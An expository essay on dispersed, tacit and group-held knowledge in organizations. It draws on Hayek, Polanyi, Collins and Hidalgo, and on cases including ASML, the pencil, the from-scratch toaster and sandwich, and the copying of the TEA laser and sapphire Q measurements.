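# Distributed and tacit knowledge that no single member of an organization possesses

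## What it means for a group to know more than its members

Organizations regularly make things that none of their members could make alone or even explain in full. An airline, a hospital or a chip factory runs on the knowledge of hundreds or thousands of people. Some of this knowledge is explicit, which means someone has recorded it in words, numbers, drawings or code, and it can be passed on without the person who holds it. Much of it exists only in what people do at work. Economists, philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists have studied such knowledge, mostly separately, and their terms (dispersed, tacit, distributed, collective) overlap enough to cause confusion.

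One example is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon chips, using extreme ultraviolet light. One machine is about the size of a double-decker bus and contains over a hundred thousand components, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), and other firms make almost all of the parts. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. Its system engineers track how a change in one part affects the rest. Yet in Bits & Chips' *Piecing together the systems puzzle is a collaborative effort* (2022), their vice president, Jan van Vlerken, said that a complete overview had become almost impossible for a single system engineer, and that a group had much better odds.

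An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese competitor that his firm could not replicate the machines even with the blueprints. The remark is second-hand, and ASML has every reason to discourage imitators. Still, Works in Progress reports that Chinese competitors have systematically tried to hire former ASML engineers, and that at least one former employee unlawfully handed over proprietary information, with no apparent narrowing of the gap. (Lack of access to the same suppliers could explain part of that.)

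People who tell stories like this one tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the knowledge is dispersed. The optics firm Zeiss knows about the mirrors, the laser firm Trumpf knows about the laser, and neither has the other's knowledge. The second is that the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words, and perhaps could not. The third is that the knowledge is group-held, meaning that it is an ability none of the members has alone and that appears only when several of them work together.

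Knowledge can be dispersed, tacit or group-held without being the other two. Two bank clerks who each hold half of a safe's combination have dispersed knowledge, but all of it is explicit. A cyclist's sense of balance is tacit, but she holds all of it herself. The timing of a string quartet is plausibly group-held, since each player adjusts to the other three and nobody can produce the result alone. These differences matter when someone tries to copy the knowledge. The clerks only need to share their halves, a new cyclist has to practise, and a rival who hires away the quartet's cellist may get very little of what made the quartet good.

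### Hayek and the planner's problem

The best-known account of dispersed knowledge is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning as part of the socialist calculation debate. He began with the planner's problem as economists usually posed it. If the planner knows what everyone wants, what resources exist and what each resource can do, finding the best use of the resources is purely a problem of logic. In the solution, the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods must be the same in all their uses.

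The condition fails if, for example, one factory could trade a kilo of copper for two kilos of aluminium and be no worse off, while another would willingly give up three kilos of aluminium for a kilo of copper. Both would gain by swapping one kilo of copper for two and a half of aluminium, so the original allocation was not the best one. A planner who knew both rates could have seen this.

Hayek objected that no planner ever has the data. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that stands idle part of the time, a surplus stock that could bridge an interruption in supply, and a shipper who earns his living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Hayek gave two reasons why reporting such facts to a central office would not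 work. First, the office works with statistics, and compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, when those differences may be the ones that matter for a decision. Second, the facts change daily, and production keeps going only because people constantly adjust, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. He concluded that decisions have to rest with the "man on the spot".

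That leaves the man on the spot ignorant of the rest of the economy, a gap Hayek thought prices could fill. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. The few people who know about it start to compete for the remaining supply, and the price rises. A canning firm far away sees only the higher price. It uses less tin, or switches some of its products to another material. The added demand raises the price of that material, so its users economize too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, and hardly any of them know why it is scarce. They do not even need to know whether demand rose or supply fell.

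Hayek did not claim that the result is perfect, and he accepted that prices do this job less well as they grow more rigid. An important limit for organizations is that prices let people coordinate without giving one person the skills of another. The canner learns from the price that he should save tin, but he does not learn how to smelt it.

Management scholars often credit Hayek with an account of tacit knowledge as well. His 1945 essay gives them some support, since he mentions how much people have to learn on the job after formal training. But most of his examples are facts that the person who knew them could state in a sentence if asked in time. *Hayek on tacit knowledge* (Oguz, 2010) traces the term in Hayek's writings to the 1960s, when he adopted it from the philosopher Michael Polanyi without endorsing all of Polanyi's conclusions.

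### Distributed knowledge in logic

Near the end of the essay, Hayek disputed the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that consumers, in valuing finished goods, automatically value the means of production too. Hayek answered that one proposition can meaningfully be said to imply another only when a single mind holds all the premises at once. If the premises are divided among different people, nobody draws the conclusion.

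Computer scientists later defined this situation exactly. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) used epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with who knows what, to study networks of computers in which each processor can act only on its own information. They defined a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact φ, written Dφ, if someone who knew everything each member knows would know φ.

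Suppose a buyer at a factory knows that this week's steel came from a new supplier (p), and a technician knows that if it did, this week's welds need longer to cool (p implies q). Neither knows what the other knows. Nobody in the factory knows that this week's welds need longer to cool (q), even though it follows from what the buyer and the technician know together.

Listing the possible situations confirms this. There are four, since p and q can each be true or false. The buyer can rule out the two in which p is false, which leaves him unsure about q. The technician can rule out only the one in which p is true and q is false, so she is also unsure about q. Together, they can rule out every situation except the one in which both p and q are true. In general, a group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in every situation that no member can rule out.

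This is the weakest kind of group knowledge that Halpern and Moses describe. Above it comes Sφ, meaning that some member knows φ, then Eφ, meaning that every member does, and at the top Cφ, common knowledge, where everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each level implies the ones below:

Cφ → … → Eφ → Sφ → Dφ → φ

Communication can raise a fact to a higher level of group knowledge. Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to someone's actually knowing "fact discovery." Their example is deadlock, a state in which processors are stuck waiting for one another. The information that there is a deadlock is spread across the network before any one processor has it, and a detection program has to bring it together. If all the processors share one memory, and their knowledge is exactly what that memory contains, the levels are equivalent.

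The upper levels matter because people who act together often need to know what the others know. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not her own. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. Their father says this aloud and asks whether either can prove that she herself is muddy. Both answer no. Each then realizes that the other would have said yes if she had seen a clean forehead, so both say yes when he asks again. They could not have worked this out without his announcement, even though both already knew that at least one of them was muddy.

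All of this applies only to knowledge that somebody can state. The φ in the formula stands for a proposition, something true or false, and pooling knowledge means combining propositions and deducing what follows. The member need not have said the proposition aloud, but whoever applies the logic must be able to write it down. A welder's knowledge that certain welds need longer to cool can be pooled this way, but the ability to weld can't be, because a feel for the torch is not a premise and the ability can't be deduced from any list of premises. The definition also relies on an imaginary person who knows everything the members know and sees all the consequences, and Hayek objected that real groups have no such person.

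### Polanyi and what people cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy, starts *The Tacit Dimension* from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His first example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, is recognizing a face. We can pick out a person we know among a million others, but we usually cannot tell how we do it.

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) discusses the difficulty of identifying a person from a description. Almost any description of a person also fits millions of others. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to his memory, but the composite picture served as only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected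 accomplice, Gold, and recognized Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. When we recognize a face, we have focal awareness of the whole and subsidiary awareness of its features, which we rely on without attending to them. He held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. If Polanyi is right, a better vocabulary would not remove the difficulty of putting such knowledge into words, because we can rely on the particulars only while attending to something else.

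Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap, and the pupil has to discover by his own intelligent effort what the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this may help in training. But a learner who has mastered each movement still has to discover how to coordinate them.

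### Collins's three kinds

But "cannot tell" may mean that nobody has told yet, that this particular person can't, or that nobody ever could. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied how scientists learn from one another, sorts out these possibilities in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not have realized that the other person needs to know. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". He adds that a learner cannot tell it from the other kinds of tacit knowledge, since learning any of them requires spending time with someone who knows. So if newcomers to an organization learn a job only from experienced colleagues,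 this does not show that nobody could write the job down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi's rule for staying upright is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle at which the bicycle leans out of balance. At the same angle, doubling the speed quadruples the radius. No human can ride by working this out, but Collins suggests that a robot with fast enough reactions might. He concludes that somatic knowledge can be explained in principle, even if not in a form its owner could use.

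A person gets collective tacit knowledge only by living in a society, and the rules of language are the standard example. Most activities mix the kinds of tacit knowledge. Cycling takes balance, which is somatic, and a sense of how to behave among other road users, which is collective. Collins says something similar of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable belongs to the community that eats the bread. Collins thought collective knowledge was the only kind that nobody could make explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he declined to prophesy. He was writing well before computer programs could produce fluent prose, so his example of language needs re-examining.

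*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* contains a serious objection to this scheme. Collins counts a skill as less tacit if a machine can perform the task, but what a typist knows about the keyboard surely does not change when an engineer builds a typing robot. On this view, Collins has classified tasks rather than anyone's knowledge. The objection seems right about the typist. The classification remains useful, however, for judging whether an organization could record or automate what its people do, because that depends on the nature of the task.

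Collins places collective tacit knowledge outside the individual, but it is not the same as group-held knowledge. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, reports that he pictures a society's brains as connected much like the neurones in one brain, with individuals as parasites on the whole. Yet a fluent speaker carries enough of her language to talk to a stranger in another country without anyone from her own community present. A group-held ability does not travel with one member in this way, so it needs separate evidence, from cases in which a team can do something that no member can do when tested alone.

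### From economies and persons to organizations

Neither Hayek nor Polanyi was writing about organizations. Hayek wrote about the whole economy, and his solution to the problem of using dispersed knowledge was the price system. Firms usually don't use prices internally, and their managers can give orders, so a firm looks more like the central board Hayek opposed than the market he admired. His argument may not apply to firms, because they are small enough for managers to know what they need to know, or firms may have the same problem and solve it by some means other than prices.

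Tsoukas (1996), in *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System*, argues that a firm has to use knowledge that no single agent has or could have, and that it has no overseeing mind. He adds that nobody can fully specify in advance which practical knowledge will be relevant, or when and where. His argument is theoretical, but ASML fits it reasonably well. Van Vlerken told Bits & Chips that mechanics, electronics and software each have their own digital version of the machine, and that the company had yet to find a practical way to build and maintain one model of the whole. He spoke of cost and upkeep, though, which is a weaker claim than saying no such model could exist.

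Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge is hard to apply to a company because his knower is a person who relies on some things while attending to others, and a company has no attention in that sense. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes him as saying that a discoverer's knowledge is personal and "as a rule, solitary". His theory of polycentric order, which Brohm (2005) applies to organizations, explains how people can coordinate their work without a central command, but it does not make the group a knower. Collins, who was interested in groups from the start, adopted the term only after a journal referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, and he later complained that Polanyi's stress on the personal had misled readers. So anyone who says that a firm knows something tacitly still has to say where the knowledge is. It may lie in the skills of particular employees,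 who could take it to a competitor, or in the way they work together, in which case the firm could lose it by reorganizing even if nobody left.

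## Making a pencil, a toaster and a sandwich from scratch

Leonard Read, founder of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organization, published the short essay *I, Pencil* in 1958. It describes the work that goes into an ordinary pencil and is narrated by the pencil itself, a Mongol 482 from the Eberhard Faber Pencil Company. Its main claim is that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make the pencil. The economist Milton Friedman retold the story in his 1980 television series *Free to Choose*, according to the Mises Wiki's entry on *I, Pencil*.

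Read traces the pencil's materials back to their sources. Loggers fell cedars in northern California and Oregon. A mill cuts the logs into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick, dries them in a kiln, tints and waxes them, then dries them again. At the factory, one machine cuts eight grooves in each slat, and another lays leads in every other slat and glues a second slat on top, which gives eight pencils. The "lead" is graphite from Ceylon mixed with clay from Mississippi and baked for several hours at 1,850°F (about 1,010°C). The metal band around the eraser is brass, so somebody has to mine zinc and copper. The eraser works because of "factice", which chemists make by reacting rapeseed oil with sulfur chloride. Each supplier has suppliers too. The loggers need saws and coffee, and the ships that carry the graphite need lighthouse keepers. By Read's account, millions of people help make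 a pencil, and even the president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny part of the know-how.

Nobody directs these people, and most of them have no interest in pencils. They work in exchange for things they want. Read concludes that governments should leave "creative energies" alone, because people will combine their know-how without orders. He says little about how people do this, though Hayek had already explained it through prices.

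Read also says that no individual knows how to deliver a nation's mail, yet a government monopoly was delivering America's mail when he wrote. So a centrally run organization can also use knowledge that no single member has in full. To justify his preference for markets, Read would have to show that they use such knowledge better, which the pencil example alone does not do.

### What "nobody knows" could mean

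The claim about the pencil could mean that nobody now knows every step, that nobody could learn every step even in a lifetime of study, or that nobody could carry out every step alone, however much they knew.

Whether anybody knows every step of making a pencil depends on where the steps begin. *Getting the Lead In* (Gray, 2004) describes how Theodore Gray made six pencils at home. He sliced a block of synthetic graphite with a power saw, cut slots in cedar boards meant for lining closets, glued in the graphite and covered it with more cedar. The pencils wrote surprisingly well. The recipe for the lead also goes back to one man, the engineer Nicolas-Jacques Conté. In 1794, when war had cut France off from English graphite, he ground up poor graphite, mixed it with wet clay and baked it in rods. Manufacturers still use a version of his process (Michigan Public, 2016).

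But Gray bought his graphite, cedar and saws. If making a pencil includes producing those, and feeding the people who produce them, Read is almost certainly right. By that standard, though, nobody knows how to boil an egg in a steel pan either. Claims about what one person could learn or do are more interesting, and two people have partly tested them.

### The toaster

Thomas Thwaites, then a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, set out to make an electric toaster from raw materials. In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2011) recounts how he bought the cheapest model he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. He counted 157 parts, or 404 when he broke every component into its smallest pieces. He could distinguish about 38 materials and thought a chemist might find more than a hundred. To have a chance of finishing, he cut the list to steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.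 He had to make every part himself, from scratch. According to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, he also meant to limit himself to the kinds of tools available before the Industrial Revolution.

Thwaites began with iron, using ore from a disused mine that had reopened as a tourist attraction. In his talk *How I built a toaster* (2010), he says that undergraduate metallurgy textbooks were useless because they were written for readers who have a smelting plant. He found better guidance in *De re metallica*, a sixteenth-century treatise, and copied a furnace from one of its woodcuts, with a leaf blower in place of the bellows. After a day and half a night of smelting, he had something that looked like iron but shattered when he hammered it. He then found a 2001 patent for smelting ore with microwaves, and got through three microwave ovens before he had enough usable metal.

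Plastic was harder to make. He asked the oil company BP to fly him to a rig to collect a jug of crude oil, but it never called back. Making polypropylene would have taken a pressure of about 200 pounds per square inch, while most pressure cookers reach 15, so a homemade vessel could have exploded. He tried potato starch instead, poured it into a mould he had carved from a tree trunk and left it outside to dry. It cracked, and snails ate some of it. He finally melted down waste plastic, arguing that future geologists will find plastic in the rock, so he was mining it early.

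Thwaites had less trouble with copper and mica. He extracted the copper by electrolysis from water that had collected in an old Welsh mine, and he found mica in the Scottish hills. Two weeks before his degree show he still had no nickel, so he bought eleven Canadian commemorative coins and melted them, which broke both Canadian law and his own rules. On the project's web page, he admits that he "cheated quite a lot". He adds that taking trains, using Wikipedia and walking to a mine in shoes he had not made were already cheating in a sense.

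The project took nine months and 1,900 miles of travel, and it cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price. The finished toaster had 23 parts and no insulation on its wires. Thwaites first tried it on a desktop power supply, which only warmed the element, according to Make's *Text Tool*. When he later connected it to the mains at a conference in Rotterdam, it toasted for about five seconds before the element melted. The element may have melted because it wasn't made of nickel-chromium wire, which has a high melting point and is used in most toasters. Thwaites had ruled that wire out because extracting chromium creates a toxic by-product.

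### The sandwich

In 2015, Andy George, a video producer in Minnesota, set himself the easier task of making a chicken sandwich from scratch. He grew wheat and vegetables, milked a cow for the cheese and killed a chicken. The sandwich took six months and cost about $1,500, which includes travel and a minimum wage for his own time, according to his video series, How to Make Everything. He told Strauss in *This From-Scratch Sandwich Has Just One Minor Problem* that his rules covered only ingredients, so he could use ordinary ovens and kitchen tools.

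Salt and sunflower oil held George up. He had no accessible salt mine nearby, so he flew to the West Coast, collected seawater and boiled it for six hours, Today reports. He had also underestimated the pressure needed to get oil out of sunflower seeds. A proper press would have cost a couple of thousand dollars, so he built one from a car jack, following instructions he found online. He called the sandwich "not bad". The vegetables were better than shop-bought ones, but the cheese was rubbery and the mayonnaise tasted unlike any he had eaten.

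### What the two men were missing

Lack of know-how explains less of this than one might expect. It fairly clearly explains George's cheese, since an experienced cheesemaker with the same milk would presumably have done better. It also explains the trouble with iron, at least in part. Thwaites told Machine Design, in *A toast to reverse engineering*, that he had assumed smelting would be easy because people have done it for thousands of years. Even with the patent, he had to experiment with heating times, crucibles and mixtures of charcoal. But in Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009), he said he would probably have mastered the old furnace with a few more tries.

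Thwaites knew roughly what conditions the reaction to make plastic required, but he had neither the oil nor a safe vessel. He couldn't get the oil partly because BP would sell him a tanker of crude but not a jug. More knowledge would not have given him a working nickel mine to use in Britain, or given the sandwich maker in Minnesota a nearby sea for salt.

Know-how and equipment are also hard to separate. Thwaites said that the smaller the scale he wanted to work on, the further back in time he had to go for a method. Much of modern metallurgists' knowledge is about running large plants, so a steelworks manager might also have struggled to smelt iron with a leaf blower.

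These attempts therefore show much more about whether one person could carry out every step alone than about whether one person could learn every step. Both men were beginners who worked for months, and both used what other people knew. Thwaites had advice from a professor of mineral processing, a retired geologist and a recycling company. A friend of his imagined someone with all the knowledge and skill needed to make a smartphone, limited only by how fast he can move. Thwaites doubted that one lifetime would be enough for the phone, or even for a toaster. If he is right, someone with all the necessary knowledge would still fail, so a lone builder's failure is weak evidence of ignorance.

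### Hidalgo's personbyte

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, proposed the personbyte as a unit for what one person can know. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the amount of knowledge one person holds. The CFA Institute's review of Hidalgo's *Why Information Grows* describes it as a limit on the knowledge and know-how one person can process. The difference matters because a person can hold less knowledge than his limit, as Thwaites presumably still did after nine months.

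By this measure, a product that requires 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people, whether they work in one organization or several. In practice it should need more, because people who work together have to know some of the same things. If each person spends a fifth of their capacity on knowledge that a colleague already has, each adds only 0.8 of a personbyte, and the product needs 100 / 0.8 = 125 people.

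Hausmann and colleagues point out that an American undergraduate degree has taken four years for about four centuries, while knowledge has grown enormously. Universities have responded by offering more kinds of degree instead of longer ones. The official American list of occupations for 2010 has 840 entries. People would be expected to specialize like this if they had a fixed capacity for knowledge, but they would also specialize without one. A dentist who could learn plumbing still has good reason to pay a plumber, because learning the trade takes years. The *Atlas* says that it would make no sense for everyone to spend their lives learning to do everything.

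Researchers cannot directly observe how much knowledge a country holds, according to *How Do We Measure Economic Complexity?*, a chapter of the *Atlas*. They infer it from what the country makes, usually from its exports. They count how many products each country exports in more than its expected share (the country's diversity) and how many countries export each product in this way (the product's ubiquity). They then use each count to correct the other.

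Suppose country A exports shirts, cars and medical scanners, B exports shirts and cars, and C exports only shirts. Only A exports scanners, and A also exports everything else, so scanners probably require a lot of knowledge. Diamonds may be just as rare among exports, but if the countries that sell them export little else, geology probably explains the rarity. Hausmann and colleagues report that their measure predicts economic growth much better than well-known indicators of education, governance or competitiveness.

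That is evidence for the index, but it does little to confirm the personbyte, because the calculation doesn't use how much one person can know. If everyone could learn twice as much, half as many people might be enough to make a scanner, and the table of exports could look the same. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) treats such measures as estimates of the combined presence of many factors, which researchers don't have to define and which may include good institutions and infrastructure as well as know-how. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, likewise present the framework as a way to measure the productive knowledge in an economy, which is a claim about countries rather than individuals.

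The personbyte also has a problem as a unit. *Knowledge is non-fungible* (2022) challenges the idea that pieces of knowledge can be added together. A hundred accountants may hold a hundred personbytes, but they can't make a scanner. Researchers could test the personbyte directly by giving teams of different sizes the same tools and enough time to train, then finding the smallest team that could make a given product. Until someone runs a test like this, the personbyte is a reasonable numerical guess about human limits.

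### Does the pencil show anything about a single firm?

In Read's story, firms mostly use each other's knowledge by buying each other's products. Eberhard Faber can buy brass without knowing how to mine zinc. A reasonable objection is that the pencil example shows how firms coordinate but says little about knowledge within a single firm.

The best reply is that joining a firm does not increase a person's capacity to learn. Hausmann (2018) calls firms networks of individuals who combine their personbytes. The *Atlas* gives the example of a shirt company, which needs people who can design, cut, sew, pack, market, distribute, raise money and get everyone to cooperate. The company can use weavers' knowledge by importing cloth, but it cannot import all the knowledge it needs this way, so some of the people who have that knowledge must be near where the shirts are made. Read's remark about the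 company president fits this, since he lists the factory chemist as someone whose know-how the president could not do without.

This reply works for dispersed knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that a pencil company's knowledge is group-held, or even that most of it is tacit. Perhaps each employee has a separate skill, and a rival could hire one person with each skill, buy the same machines and start selling pencils within a year. Chip factories are harder to explain this way, because a company can struggle to repeat its own process at a second site. Read's essay doesn't describe anyone trying to open a second pencil factory, so it offers no evidence either way.

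## How laboratories learned to copy a new laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new high-pressure gas laser, and laboratories in Britain set out to build their own. This case provides evidence that the pencil story lacks, because people were trying to copy something that already worked. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how each British laboratory learned to build the laser.

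The device was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power. The electric discharge that energizes the gas has to be uniform, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere it usually collapses into an arc. Before the announcement, nobody else had got a gas laser to work much above half an atmosphere. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. They also sent the discharge across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable.

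A lack of equipment held back Thwaites's toaster, but it doesn't explain well why laboratories had trouble copying the TEA laser. A TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He asked each for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found no others. He interviewed members of all seven in depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The case suited him because a laser either works or doesn't,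 so nobody could wrongly believe they had learned to build one.

### What it took to build one

Although several had tried, nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. About thirteen papers citing the original article came out every quarter, but reading mostly helped scientists learn who had done what.

The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. One visit was often not enough, and scientists who came home and failed would go back or telephone with more questions. Collins diagrammed the twelve transfers of information that had helped laboratories build their early lasers. Four involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. Personal ties also determined who could learn from whom. In eleven of the twelve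 cases, the laboratories had exchanged information before or had people who knew each other, directly or indirectly. One North American link came about because a scientist had been best man at a wedding.

Collins also reported that nobody could pass on the skill as a "middle man" without having built a laser himself. In *Changing Order* (1985), he restated this as one of his main findings. The evidence is thinner than the later wording suggests. All the laboratories that acted as sources had working lasers, but anyone would ask those laboratories first. His interviewees also described two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the device. Attempts to learn from successful builders often failed too, so these two failures are weak evidence.

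He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. A French laboratory and the British defence laboratory he called Grimbledon had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. People learned from others through contact, but a sufficiently skilled group could perhaps have built the laser without it.

### Why nobody could write full instructions

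The people who had working lasers did not fully understand them. The more advanced version, the "double discharge" laser, came from attempts to improve the first one. Its developers replaced a row of pins with fins, which did not work well, and then added wires to make the electric field less uniform. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had in mind. One scientist told Collins that he had four theories of how such lasers worked that contradicted each other.

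Builders could overlook something important. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, roughly how strongly the transformer resists changes in current. He said that only previous experience had enabled him to see this. People at the time thought the inductance quite insignificant, so no instructions written before he noticed this would have specified it.

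Builders could also aim for unnecessary precision. One model needed electrodes with a curved shape called a Rogowski profile. The laboratory that had developed it supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the job impossible. Yet two other lasers worked perfectly well with cruder electrodes. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

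Good instructions depend on knowing what can be left out. *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* illustrates this with the British cookery writer Delia Smith, who explains how to make toast in nine steps. No recipe, however detailed, could list everything that makes no difference. The temperature of the cook's hands matters for pastry but not for a casserole, and the phase of the moon matters for neither. Cooks know this from having cooked other things, but nobody had equivalent experience with a new kind of laser.

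One way around the problem is to copy everything, whether or not it seems important, as chip manufacturers later did. A British group that entered the field late built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, and they gave up without being able to explain why. They could copy only the features they had noticed. They may also have given up too soon, because another scientist told Collins that laboratories' big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. If each day's result were independent, a good copy of such a laser would fail five days in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

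### Were the laboratories hiding things?

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the scientists were competitors and did not want to help each other. Collins found plenty of evidence for it. Almost everyone told him at first that their laboratory was open to visitors. But some laboratories showed guests only part of the apparatus, and others answered questions without volunteering anything. A visitor who did not know what to ask would leave without the crucial detail and with no grounds for complaint. One scientist said he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to the tactic only by asking detailed technical questions.

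The journal articles had the same problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is enough to show you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The early papers were meant to establish who had been first, so the fact that nobody could build a laser from them is poor evidence that the knowledge was tacit. A better test would be an article that tried to tell readers everything. One appeared as Collins was writing, with scale drawings, photographs and lists of part numbers. An American laboratory began following it by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work.

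Concealment cannot explain all the failures to copy the laser, though. Some scientists misunderstood their own lasers, and those who did not realize that the transformer mattered could not have been hiding its importance. Some visitors examined a working laser closely, in an open atmosphere, and still failed to copy it. Grimbledon was open with British universities, apparently because it was so far ahead that they posed little threat, but the universities still needed repeated help.

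Both causes contributed to the electrode episode. The laboratory that supplied the equations probably did not know that rough electrodes would do. But other laboratories knew by then, and anyone could have explained the banister rail in a sentence. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000. When he told British laboratories about each other, they made no new contacts, and when he deliberately passed news of useful progress from one laboratory to another, the second did not follow it up.

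### Sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

The two explanations are easier to separate when the person with the skill is trying to pass it on. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes such a case. For about twenty years, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an unusually long time. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, Q, which is higher when vibrations die away more slowly. The team reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. The result mattered to physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors because mirrors with a higher Q would add less noise.

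A vibration of frequency f falls to half its amplitude in a time

t = Q × ln 2 / (πf)

The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million gives about 37 minutes, and a Q of 50 million gives less than 5. (Collins says that the ringing can last for tens of years, but he seems to have read Q as a number of seconds.)

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration fades. Energy also leaks out through the thread, the clamp that holds it and any remaining air, which makes the measured Q lower than the sapphire's true Q. An unskilled experimenter therefore gets a low number and can easily mistake it for a property of the sapphire.

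In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire, which the Glasgow team tested for three weeks with twenty different suspensions, but they never measured more than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million.

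The Glasgow team learned about materials from Checkhov. They had hung the crystal on steel piano wire, but he used fine Chinese silk, which he greased with lard or sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The team adopted the ear method and found that the results depended on whose ear it was, so their notebooks have entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread". Checkhov also used a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal. He halved the time they spent pumping out air before each run, since trial runs did not need the best vacuum. Most of all, they learned patience from him, because he would go on making tiny changes for days after repeated runs had given a result they would have accepted by lunchtime.

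Collins gives five reasons why people may fail to pass on knowledge like this unless they meet:

- **Concealment.** The expert keeps back a trick of the trade, or a journal has no room for it.
- **Mismatched salience.** The expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so one does not think to mention a detail and the other does not think to ask. The length of the thread may be an example.
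- **Ostensive knowledge.** The expert has to show it, because words and pictures are not enough. The right amount of grease was partly like this.
- **Unrecognized knowledge.** The expert does something that matters without realizing it, and the learner picks up the habit without realizing it either.
- **Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.** People do some things, such as forming sentences in their own language, without knowing how, and others learn them only by immersion. Collins did not think that any of this passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both teams already shared the language of science.

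Much of this could be put into words once somebody knew it needed saying. In Collins's later division of tacit knowledge, it would presumably be relational. Some of it was even in print. The 1985 English translation of a book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film "(e.g., pork fat)" where the thread touches the crystal, and included a diagram with a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram as a rough sketch, and the Glasgow team, who had used a different grease, could not tell from the book which details to take literally.

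Checkhov worked hard to help and still needed two visits, so concealment is a poor explanation for the last year of failure. It may explain more of the previous twenty years, when the Russians did nothing to correct the belief that their crystals might have been specially developed for the military, and the Cold War kept the two sides apart. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the result using tungsten wire, so contact was not strictly necessary here either.

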